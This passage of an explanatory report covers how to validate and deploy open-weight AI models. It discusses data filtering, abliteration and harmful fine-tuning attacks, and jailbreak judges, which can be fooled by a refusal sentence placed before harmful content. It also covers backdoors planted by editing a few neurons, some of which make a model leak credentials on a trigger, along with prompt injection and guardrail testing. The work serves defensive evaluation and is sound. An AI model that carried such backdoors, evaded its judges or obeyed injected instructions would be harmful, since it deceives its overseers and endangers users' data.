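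A worst-case capability test of a model trained on filtered data should include open-book questions and web search. If the model is still no more useful than existing tools with these aids, the developer has a strong case for release. If it becomes much more useful, the developer can claim only that the knowledge is missing from the weights.

### Replications and contrary results

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found filtering harder to undo than unlearning. They then added active suppression, which interrupts ordinary training with steps that make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. In 1-billion-parameter models, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to make the model predict medical papers normally again. O'Brien and colleagues had tried another active method, training on deliberately false biology, but it gave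 no convincing benefit and often raised the models' biothreat scores.

The suppression result needs testing with other kinds of attack. TAR made fine-tuning look difficult until testers started with a lower learning rate, and suppression might create a similar obstacle. The result is also for medical knowledge, which is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Evidence on model size is encouraging but limited. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in Rathi and Radford's (2026) experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Refusals show the reverse pattern, since removing them exposes more capability in larger models. But the largest model in these experiments is tiny by current standards, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear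 whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filtering.

The protein paper also raises doubts about models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data of Evo 2, a DNA model. Other researchers improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Nobody knows how much protection the filter had given, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

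The clearest contrary result comes from gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction. Halving the material is much milder than removing it, and the two models may have differed in other ways, so this result does not refute *Deep Ignorance*. But it does show that "we filtered the data" is too vague a claim, and validators should ask how much the developer removed and how it checked the effect. Casper and colleagues find that many model cards omit these details.

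### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Detailed facts about dangerous pathogens fit that description. A model without them can still write software, translate contracts or explain how cells divide.

Offensive hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. The skills needed to find and exploit a flaw in a program are close to those needed to find and fix it, and both build on general programming. Removing the relevant text could leave a model unable to help defenders or even to write secure code. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The gpt-oss results also suggest that removing hacking texts might achieve little, since the model failed mainly because it planned and used tools poorly. Hacking ability can rise as developers improve those general abilities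 for legitimate customers.

Filtering also seems poorly suited to changing how a model behaves. In earlier studies, models trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can produce abuse, or try to comply with a harmful request, without specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that, even within science, filtering has worked better for whole fields than for narrow topics.

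The developer of the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model filtered out texts about pathogens but relied on refusals to prevent help with cyberattacks. This division is sensible, but it gives the validator two different tasks. For pathogens, the validator should mainly test whether the knowledge is missing and how much outside material would restore it. For cyberattacks, the validator should expect the stripped model to be about as capable as its general programming ability allows, and compare it with other stripped open-weight models.

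### Attackers who come later

Even a worst-case capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI's testers had excellent tools and more expertise than most attackers, so they probably overestimated what an ordinary user could do, but they may well have underestimated what a skilled team could do with the same weights in two years.

Such a team could use material created after the test. OpenAI used o3 to write some of its training examples, and a later attacker could use a much stronger model. Better software for running a model through long tasks may also help. Wallace and colleagues used only basic tools, and their hacking puzzles included no previously unknown flaws in real software. O'Brien and colleagues also expect that other attacks could extract more from their models than theirs did.

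By then, newer open-weight models may offer the same abilities with less effort, but developers should not count on that for a model far ahead of its open-weight rivals.

Validators can allow for later attackers by giving the model more help than today's attackers would have, such as hints or documents it is missing. A model that still fails has some margin of safety. Validators can also report how the model's score changes with effort. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. They note that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code in private, but might be deterred on a live network, where each failure risks detection.

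## Scoring the results and stating their uncertainty

An attack success rate depends on both the attacked model and who decides which answers are harmful. A full search produces far more answers than people can read, so testers usually leave the marking to another AI model, known as a judge. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same marking instructions and the same 900 answers, which one model had written in response to jailbreak prompts. The share marked compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across judges.

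### Refusal, correctness and usefulness

Refusals are the easiest thing to count. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) recounts that early studies treated an attack as successful whenever the answer did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. But an answer that is not a refusal can still give no help. The *TamperBench* team read ten outputs from the untampered Llama-3-8B base model and found that six continued the user's question instead of answering it. In Bin Safi's experiment, the reference judge classified 52% of the answers as non-refusals, but only 17% as supplying the harmful content.

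An answer can also comply with a harmful request but be wrong. A detailed recipe with an invented ingredient could still get a high StrongREJECT score. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for more than 6,600 answers, counting an attempt to comply as harmful even if the code it contained would not run. They also cite research in which many apparent successes were invented or practically useless. To measure correctness, testers need questions with known answers or tasks that clearly succeed or fail, such as breaking into a practice server.

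Even a correct answer may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Measuring how much it adds requires experts, or trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. The compliance rate is a reasonable measure of whether a refusal-based defence has survived, but it is a poor guide to how much danger follows if the defence has failed.

Testers should also set rules for awkward cases before marking begins. In Bin Safi's experiment, some answers to a question about stealing card data explained how to protect it instead. Treating such answers as evasions rather than refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Testers also need a rule for broken text. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 315 answers in Swahili, 133 of them as unsafe and 71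 as invalid. The unsafe share is 42% if the total includes the invalid answers and 55% if it excludes them.

### How judges go wrong

Three small judges, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, caused most of the spread in Bin Safi's results. The instructions included a category for evasive answers, such as a retreat into fiction or a general overview without harmful detail. Jailbreak prompts often ask for harmful content in those forms, and the small judges tended to mark the resulting answers as evasive. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B marked none as compliant, while the reference judge marked 128. Their labels still matched on 78% of the answers because most were plain refusals.

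High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers the judge put in each category, since a count of 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones is an obvious reason to check by hand. Removing the three small judges narrowed the range on the first set only to 12% to 25%.

Accuracy can mislead in the same way. One of Mu's test sets contains 330 answers, of which humans labeled 73 as successful attacks, so a judge that labeled every answer a failed attack would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 65% of the answers it flagged were real successes. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately, did best. It was right 95.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks.

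*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a model trained as a judge against general models given only marking instructions, on 596 human-labelled answers. The trained judge was the HarmBench classifier, which Kuo and colleagues used for their main results on SEAM and TAR. It caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. The three general models, all small, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

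The general models' verdicts were also easy to change. When Gao added a single sentence of refusal before harmful answers that these models had flagged, the models reversed their verdicts on 39% to 88% of the answers. A defended model that apologises and then complies could therefore be scored as safe. The HarmBench classifier was resistant to this change, but an attack that used its weights reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Testers should use a different judge from the one the developer used to train the defence, because the training may have exploited that judge's mistakes.

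Scores from different judges are not comparable, even when one judge is trained to reproduce the other's scores. In *TamperBench*, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks with the main judge and 0.76 with a small judge trained this way.

### Correcting a reported rate

Testers can correct for a judge's errors if they know how often it makes each kind. Let t be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r is then

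r = s·t + f·(1 − t), which gives t = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It flags 40 of the 50 harmful answers and 19 of the 950 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 5.9% when the true rate is 5%. The measured rate is close only because the two errors partly cancel. If the true rate were 80%, the measured rate with the same judge would be 64%.

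Gao uses a simpler correction, as do Schwinn and colleagues. They multiply the reported rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In this example the share is 40 out of 59, or 68%, and the corrected rate is 4%. The correction removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed, so a validator who relied on it could make a defence look safer than it is.

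The error rates also have to be measured on answers like those in the test. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers in that collection. Yet it flagged only 2% of the SEAM model's answers to BeaverTails before any attack, so it must make far fewer mistakes on those answers, most of which were presumably plain refusals. Schwinn and colleagues found that four judges did little better than chance on answers that another judge had already flagged, a selection that left out most of the easy refusals.

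A small sample makes the correction unreliable. If testers check 100 harmless answers and find two false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.2% to 7%. A reported rate of 5.9% could then mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 7%, even if s is exactly 80%.

For a claim based on 300 requests, having people read every answer from the strongest attack is simpler. They should not know which model or attack produced an answer, and at least two should label each one, because people disagree too. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of annotators gave the same label to 85% of a shared sample of 40 answers.

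### What zero successes prove

An attack that never works in a test may still work occasionally. If each trial succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 0 successes in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 5,800 trials without a success.

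The bound covers only the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. Three hundred failed jailbreak prompts do not bound the success rate of fine-tuning attacks, and 300 failed attempts with one fine-tuning method do not bound the success rate of another method.

Testers also have to be clear about what counts as a trial. If they fine-tune the model once and then send it 300 harmful requests, they have tested 300 requests but only one training run. Five failed runs with different seeds give an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next run succeeds, and 20 failed runs give 14%. Related requests should not count as separate trials either. Bin Safi's 900 prompts, for example, were 100 requests, each disguised in nine ways.

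The judge's errors can be much larger than this statistical uncertainty. With the Llama-3.1-8B judge, the measured success rate was zero, which in 900 trials would give an upper bound of 0.3%. With the reference judge, the rate for the same answers was 14%.

### How searching raises the score

Kuo and colleagues measured how the success of abliteration grows with the number of attempts. Their attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 96 configurations, which vary the layer edited and the strength of the edit. A request counts as broken if any configuration tried produces a harmful answer. The table gives the results for SEAM on BeaverTails with configurations chosen at random, alongside the rates expected if each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success.

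| Configurations tried | Requests broken | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 39% | 56% |
| 96 (all) | 73% | 98% |

The measured rates are lower partly because some requests are harder to break than others. A success rate of 4% means that about four of the 96 configurations work on the average request. But none of the 96 worked on 27% of the requests, so an average of about five must have worked on each of the others. In an extreme case where half the requests had an 8% chance of breaking per attempt and the other half had none, the average success rate would still be 4%, but no number of attempts could break more than 50% of the requests.

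The attempts are also correlated. Editing neighbouring layers probably has similar effects, so a request that resists one configuration is likely to resist the next. Some configurations are far stronger than others. Kuo and colleagues picked the best one using a separate set of requests, and it alone broke 58%. A random sample of 20 has a 21% chance of including it.

Validators should therefore report the measured rate at several budgets and not extrapolate from a single attempt. The 58% is the rate for one edited copy that somebody could publish for others to use. The 73% is the rate for an attacker who will try up to 96 copies on every request. The 4% would apply only to someone who tries one configuration at random and then stops. Choosing one configuration in advance can also give a misleadingly low rate. On HarmBench, the configuration chosen this way broke 8% of requests, while the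 best of five broke 90%.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it has an independent 2% chance of flagging each harmless answer, the chance of at least one false alarm in 96 is 86%. Schwinn and colleagues studied this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested and the lowest after correction. False alarms may account for some of the rise in SEAM's failure rate from 58% to 73%, but they cannot explain most of the failure, because a single configuration reached 58% with one answer per request. A person should check at least one flagged answer for every request that counts as broken.

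### What an attack costs

Developers often describe durability as the number of fine-tuning steps that a defence withstands. This number can mislead because a step may process eight examples or 80, and may change the weights slightly or a lot. In one experiment, Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned defended models on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and went through the set 20 times. This attack can be described as using 100 harmful examples or as processing 20,000 examples in total, and the number of steps depends on how many examples each step processes. Abliteration takes no training steps, so withstanding 10,000 steps doesn't show how well a defence would resist it.

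The number of different harmful examples shows how much material an attacker must find or write, but more data doesn't always help much. In a *TamperBench* experiment, increasing the number from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

Testers can compare attacks that work in different ways by the computing time each one takes. They should report this time as hours on a named model of graphics card rather than in dollars, since prices change, and include failed trials. If an attack works once in 40 trials and each trial costs $3, finding the successful attack costs $120 and repeating it costs $3.

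Skilled labour is harder to measure than computing and may well cost more. Testers can record their hours and describe their experience. They should record the work of devising an attack separately from the work of repeating it, because once someone publishes the code, the next attacker needs very little skill.

### The results table

The next table uses invented figures to show how a validator might report the cyber claim for the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model. The claim allowed 20 attempts and 500 hours of graphics-card time. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals based on 300 requests. The figures for lost ability and needless refusals are for the run with the worst result.

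| Attack class | Valid runs | Failed runs | Worst case | Average | Loss of general ability | Needless refusals | Card-hours | Staff-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 1% (0–3%) | 1% | None | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| Abliteration and prefilling | 6 | 0 | 6% (4–9%) | 3% | 1% | 2% | 10 | 15 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 6 | 2 | 8% (5–12%) | 4% | 6% | 1% | 320 | 60 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 3 | 0 | 2% (1–4%) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 60 | 10 |
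| Combinations | 2 | 1 | 7% (5–10%) | 5% | 7% | 1% | 90 | 40 |

The worst result, 8%, is below the claim's limit of 10%, but its confidence interval extends to 12%. The developer and the testers should agree beforehand whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval has to be below the limit. With 1,000 requests, a result of 8% would have an interval of about 6.5% to 9.8% and would pass by either standard.

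The report should distinguish runs that failed because the software crashed from runs that failed because the model lost too much general ability to meet the utility constraint, since a crash is not evidence that the model resisted the attack. For runs that broke the constraint, the report should still give the harmfulness score, so that readers can see how a looser constraint would change the results.

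Needless refusals in the first row show how much the defence inconveniences ordinary users. Kuo and colleagues gave harmless instructions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused 0.1% of them with ordinary refusal training, 2.6% with SEAM and 2.4% with TAR. Their own defence against abliteration raised the rate from zero to 11% on a small Gemma model. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses more polite evasions. Everyday instructions are also an easy test. XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that look unsafe, is closer to what a security researcher might ask.

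The table needs a note on how the testers produced the scores. Under Bin Safi's reporting list, testers should give the exact judge, its full instructions, the number of answers in each category, how often the judge contradicts itself, the source of the requests, and whether people checked any of the marking. They should also report the compliance and non-refusal rates together. The note should also give the judge's error rates on a sample of answers from the same attacks, because readers can't correct the reported figures without them.

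## Checking the copy that will run in production

A validation report covers the exact file that the testers attacked. An organisation that adopts the model usually runs something else. It may have downloaded a repackaged copy from a third party, compressed it to fit cheaper hardware, trained it on its own records, and surrounded it with instructions, documents and software tools. Each of these steps can change how the model behaves, so the adopter needs to make four checks, in this order:

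1. Confirm where the file came from and that nobody has altered it.
2. Test the exact version that will run, after any compression or fine-tuning.
3. Test the whole system, including its prompts, tools, document search and guardrails.
4. Repeat the affected tests after each change.

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026. Help Net Security summarises the guidance in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Microsoft and NVIDIA both have a commercial interest in the subject, since NVIDIA publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft sells cloud computing and security software.

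### Where the file came from

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise adopters to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is the record of who made a file and who has changed it since. Behavioural tests cannot establish it, because the developer's original and an altered copy could both refuse the same 300 harmful requests.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight changes it. If a bank calculates the same hash that the validation report lists, it has the file that the testers examined. But the bank must get the listed hash from a source it trusts. RTAPulse's *Whose Hash, Whose Key, Whose Pin* points out that a hash on the same server as the weights shows only that the download arrived intact. Someone who takes over the server can replace both.

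A digital signature makes this substitution harder. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who controls only the download site cannot forge the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, promotes the practice in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). CoSAI's *Building Trust in AI Supply Chains* describes three levels: a signature on one model, a chain of signatures linking a derived model to its originals, and structured statements that software can check against an organisation's policy. A bank that downloads a copy compressed by a third party needs the chain, because the third party's signature alone does not show which model was compressed.

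NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise the adopter to record its integrity as an open risk.

A model file can also harm the computer that opens it. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, warn that developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run code when someone loads the file. They add that a scan by the hosting site does not guarantee that a file is safe. An adopter should prefer a format that stores only data and open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine first.

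### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

A valid signature shows who signed a file, but the signer may have knowingly or unknowingly published a model with a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model do something an attacker chose when a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units whose combined outputs determine its next word. In an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, the altered copy produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test tasks with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, at 51% and 84% in two versions, but the altered model scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and computer use.

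Help Net Security describes two more experiments. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to put a backdoor in a small Qwen model, which then output a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered about 0.02% of a model's parameters, in a memory component that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. Both are researchers' demonstrations, so they don't show how common backdoored models are.

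*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that backdoored models pass standard safety evaluations. If testers send 10,000 prompts and get a normal answer to every one, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of bad answers to prompts of that kind. But the attacker knows the trigger and can use it in every prompt, so the bound offers no protection against the attacker.

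Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) emphasises that inspecting the weights can reveal some of what behavioural tests miss. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of the backdoored copies and 9.7% of the clean ones. If one download in 1,000 were backdoored, the detector would probably flag it along with about 97 clean ones, so a flagged copy would have less than a 1% chance of being backdoored. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate. The next step is to compare the copy with the model it supposedly came from, which an adopter can do only if it knows the copy's provenance. Ordinary fine-tuning and compression change many weights, whereas this kind of backdoor changes a few by a lot.

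Another Microsoft scanner looks for triggers in text that the model produces unprompted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried only the scanner's text-sampling step on a different backdoor, and only one of 512 outputs was related to that backdoor. A clean scan is therefore some evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner was built to find, but little evidence against others.

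An operator can also introduce a backdoor itself by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The operator should therefore check the origin of its fine-tuning data as carefully as that of the model.

### Testing the compressed or fine-tuned version

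Most operators compress a model by quantisation. Storing each weight of the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model in half a byte instead of two bytes would shrink it from 16 gigabytes to about 4. Half a byte can represent only 16 different values, so the software has to round nearly every weight. This rounding may make the model comply with some requests that it refused before compression.

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its task performance. A copy may therefore serve customers as well as before but answer some requests the original would have refused, and ordinary quality checks would not reveal the change.

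The operator should start by repeating the validation report's no-attack test on the unmodified download. If the result differs from the report, the test set-ups probably differ, and the operator should find out why before going further. The operator can then put the same requests to the modified copy and compare the answers one by one.

Comparing the original model and its compressed copy request by request can reveal a change that the totals alone could hide. Suppose the original fulfils 3 of 300 harmful requests and the compressed copy fulfils 12. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0–3% and 2–7%. But the compressed copy fulfils 10 requests that the original refused, and refuses one that the original fulfilled. If compression had no effect, each of these 11 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 10 going in the harmful direction would then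 be 12/2,048, or 0.6%, so compression has almost certainly weakened the refusals.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can do similar damage, which is why *TamperBench* includes it among its attacks. The operator should run its main test after the last modification, because compression and fine-tuning may do more damage together than either does alone. Keeping a copy of the model from each stage makes it easier to find which stage caused a bad result. The operator can then try milder compression, or mix refusals into the fine-tuning data, and test again.

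A model trained on private records may also repeat them. To check for this, the operator can add records for a few invented customers to the training data and see whether testers can get the model to reveal their details.

### Testing the whole system

External guardrails are among the most useful safeguards in production, where users cannot remove them. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend several layers of controls that operators can update faster than they can retrain the model, including filters on requests and answers, access restrictions, rate limits, and human oversight.

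Testers should attack the system with the guardrails on, to see what customers could do, and again with them off, to see how much the system depends on them. Multiplying the separate failure rates of the model and its guardrails can understate the risk. If a model fulfils 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers, only 1% would get through if the failures were independent, but up to 10% would if the same disguises get past both. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested layered guardrails that had stopped every standard attack on one collection of highly dangerous requests. A stronger attack succeeded on 71% of those requests.

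The tests also need to include long conversations. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports Cisco's tests of eight open-weight models. Attacks using a single prompt had an average success rate of 13%, compared with 64% for attacks spread over several turns. One model generated the attacks and another judged the answers, and the paper warns that the results may include errors in both directions. The gap is still large enough that a test using only single prompts could badly understate the risk in a chat service.

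Connecting a model to search also exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to follow. Testers can plant harmless instructions in a test copy of the document collection and count how often the model follows them.

The operator can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. Search software, for example, should return only the records that the logged-in customer may see, whatever query the model sends. Such limits also help against backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) explains that cleaning the input cannot remove a backdoor's trigger unless the operator knows what the trigger is, whereas software that checks an agent's actions works without access to the weights or training data. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials and sensitive files out of the model's reach, logging its commands and network traffic,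 and requiring approval for consequential actions.

### What public comparisons offer

An adopter with little money may want to rely on published tests. The Combating Terrorism Center counts hundreds of public benchmarks of AI models' capabilities, but almost no systematic tests of whether the models are safe to use. Several newer comparisons have begun to fill this gap.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026, with 17 benchmarks. According to the news site iAfrica, prompt injection compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A difference that large is a good reason to prefer one model to another for work that involves reading outside documents. These figures are not comparable with success rates for single attacks, because a 17% success rate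 per attack would reach 94% after 15 attacks if they were independent.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. Gray Swan (2026) also names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers, reports $40 million of new investment led by two venture capital firms, and promotes its software for protecting AI systems while they run. It therefore tests some of its own customers' models, and it benefits if adopters conclude that models need extra protection. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with NVIDIA, although NVIDIA's model did worst on prompt injection.

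Cisco's tests have a similar conflict of interest, since the company ran them with its own AI Defense product and recommends buying such products. The results also varied a lot between rounds of testing. Multi-turn attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b succeeded 40% of the time in the 2025 paper, but 80% when Cisco tested it again in 2026, so an adopter should compare models only within the same round. Even within a round, rankings can mislead. The model with the lowest multi-turn success rate in 2025 was a Gemma model with one billion parameters. Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety, but a model that small may also have been less able to write a harmful answer.

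Other comparisons measure different things. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, which helps show whether a model's safeguards make it less useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the index uses a list of risks developed by NVIDIA and Microsoft, so a model developer helped decide what it covers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards reliably. In *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned and published, Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed all three open-weight models.

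How safe open-weight models appear relative to closed ones can depend on the measure used. Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation, while *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* found the two groups similar on safety overall, with open-weight models notably worse only on biological risks.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says that organisations hosting an open-weight model themselves want to know that it is reasonably aligned by default. Public comparisons are best suited to showing this default behaviour, so they are useful for drawing up a shortlist. They cannot show how the model will behave after an operator compresses it, trains it on private records and adds its own tools and filters. Resistance to prompts is also weak evidence of resistance to tampering.

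### When to test again

Each change to the system puts some results out of date and leaves others intact.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning or compression | Origin and weight checks, harmful requests, general ability, then the whole system |
| New software for running the model | Harmful requests and general ability, compared answer by answer with the old set-up |
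| New instructions or guardrails | Attacks on the whole system, and needless refusals |
| New tool or source of documents | Prompt injection, and access to private records |
| Newly published attack or vulnerability | That attack, against the current system |

Operators should also stop their software from fetching new versions of a model automatically, since the weights could otherwise change without anyone testing them. Keeping the previous version lets operators switch back if a new one fails a test.

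Some triggers come from outside the organisation. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for new variants of the model, changes to the sites that distribute it, new methods of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. They urge operators to respond promptly because attackers may use the same information.

### A bank's modified copy

Suppose the bank downloads the 8-billion-parameter model, compresses it to 4 gigabytes and fine-tunes it on customer records. It then connects the model to a tool that searches the bank's help pages and the public web. The developer's validation report contains the hypothetical results from the previous section and tests of the model's knowledge of pathogens.

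| Result in the validation report | Does it hold for the bank's system? |
|---|---|
| The download's hash and signature | Yes, for the original file. The bank should sign its modified copy and record what it changed. |
| At most 8% of harmful requests fulfilled after tampering | Only for the published weights. Customers cannot tamper with the bank's copy, so the bank needs a new test only if it publishes that copy. |
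| Little knowledge of pathogens in the weights | Probably, since customer records would not add any. The bank must test again with search switched on, because search could supply the knowledge. |
| 1% of harmful requests fulfilled with no attack | No. Compression and fine-tuning may both have changed this. |
| 6% needless refusals | No. The bank should measure this with its own customers' questions. |
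| Guardrail model's performance | No. The bank must test it with its own instructions, documents and search tool. |

The report has no results on whether the model reveals the records it trained on, whether a web page can take control of it, or whether one customer can reach another's data, so the bank has to run those tests from scratch.

Suppose the modified copy passes every test except the one for prompt injection, where it follows 30 of 200 instructions planted in web pages. The bank could remove web search and let the model read only the bank's own help pages, which outsiders cannot edit. It would then need to repeat the prompt-injection test and check that the model still answers customers' questions well. It would not need to repeat the tests of the model on its own, because the weights have not changed.

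## What makes a validation independent

The bank in the last example relied on a validation report for everything it could not test itself. How much it should trust that report depends partly on who wrote it, what they could examine and who could stop them from publishing. Developers accept that who does the testing matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers.

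### The developer, its partners and strangers

A developer knows its own model best. It can document what it removed from the training data and which attacks broke earlier versions of the defence, and outsiders can rarely establish either without its help. Its report of a failure is also highly credible, because it had a strong incentive not to disclose it. For example, the paper that introduced TAR reported that the refusal-protecting version did little against fine-tuning, and that result needed no independent confirmation. A developer's report of a pass is much weaker evidence, because the same people built the defence, chose the attacks and decided when to stop testing.

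An outside team working under an agreement with the developer can test the model before release and confirm or contradict the developer's figures. The agreement may also let the developer limit what the team publishes. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post reporting the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. Readers can reasonably take the findings as METR's own, but they cannot tell what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

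A team with no relationship to the developer can publish whatever it finds. It can leave little doubt that a defence fails by describing an attack that other researchers can repeat. It has more trouble showing that a defence works, because it usually lacks the undefended version of the model and the details of the defence.

The same organisation may work with a developer on one test and without it on another. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels past evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership" and those of DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". A validation report should label each test this way, because an evaluator's general reputation does not show whether a particular test was independent.

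### Why outside results are worse

Casper and colleagues give the broadest evidence that results depend on who does the testing. In their comparison, designers claimed that their defenses could withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the defenses failed within several hundred training steps in outside tests.

The units differ, so the size of the gap depends on how many examples each step processes. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps amount to 9,600 examples, which is already in the thousands. At the same rate, a claim of 50,000 examples would equal about 1,560 steps, roughly five times the outside figure of 300. The gap could therefore be large, small or nonexistent, depending on the paper.

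Several other things could widen the gap without any bias on the designers' part:

- Outside teams use different attacks and measures. A designer who reports the average of 26 attacks and an outsider who reports the worst of them can both be right.
- Outsiders come later, so they know how the defence works and have newer attacks.
- Journals and conferences favour surprises. A designer whose defence fails may never publish it, and an outsider whose attack fails has little to write about.
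- Outsiders make mistakes too, as the *TamperBench* team may have done when it rebuilt published defences.

Better evidence comes from cases in which outsiders used the designers' own materials. Qi and colleagues reran TAR's attack code and succeeded with attacks that had seemed to fail. TAR's designers later reduced their claim from 5,000 steps to hundreds of steps, a roughly tenfold drop. Similarly, the *TamperBench* team used the RSN-Tune designers' code and failed to reproduce the method's protection.

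These cases are few, and the outsiders chose which defences to examine, so the cases don't show how often self-reported results are wrong. They also aren't evidence of dishonesty. TAR's designers had hit a software fault, and single runs of an attack can fail by luck. But people who want a defence to work have less reason to rerun an attack that has just failed. Even if bias explains none of the gap, a validator still needs outside tests, because real attackers will also be outsiders with their own methods.

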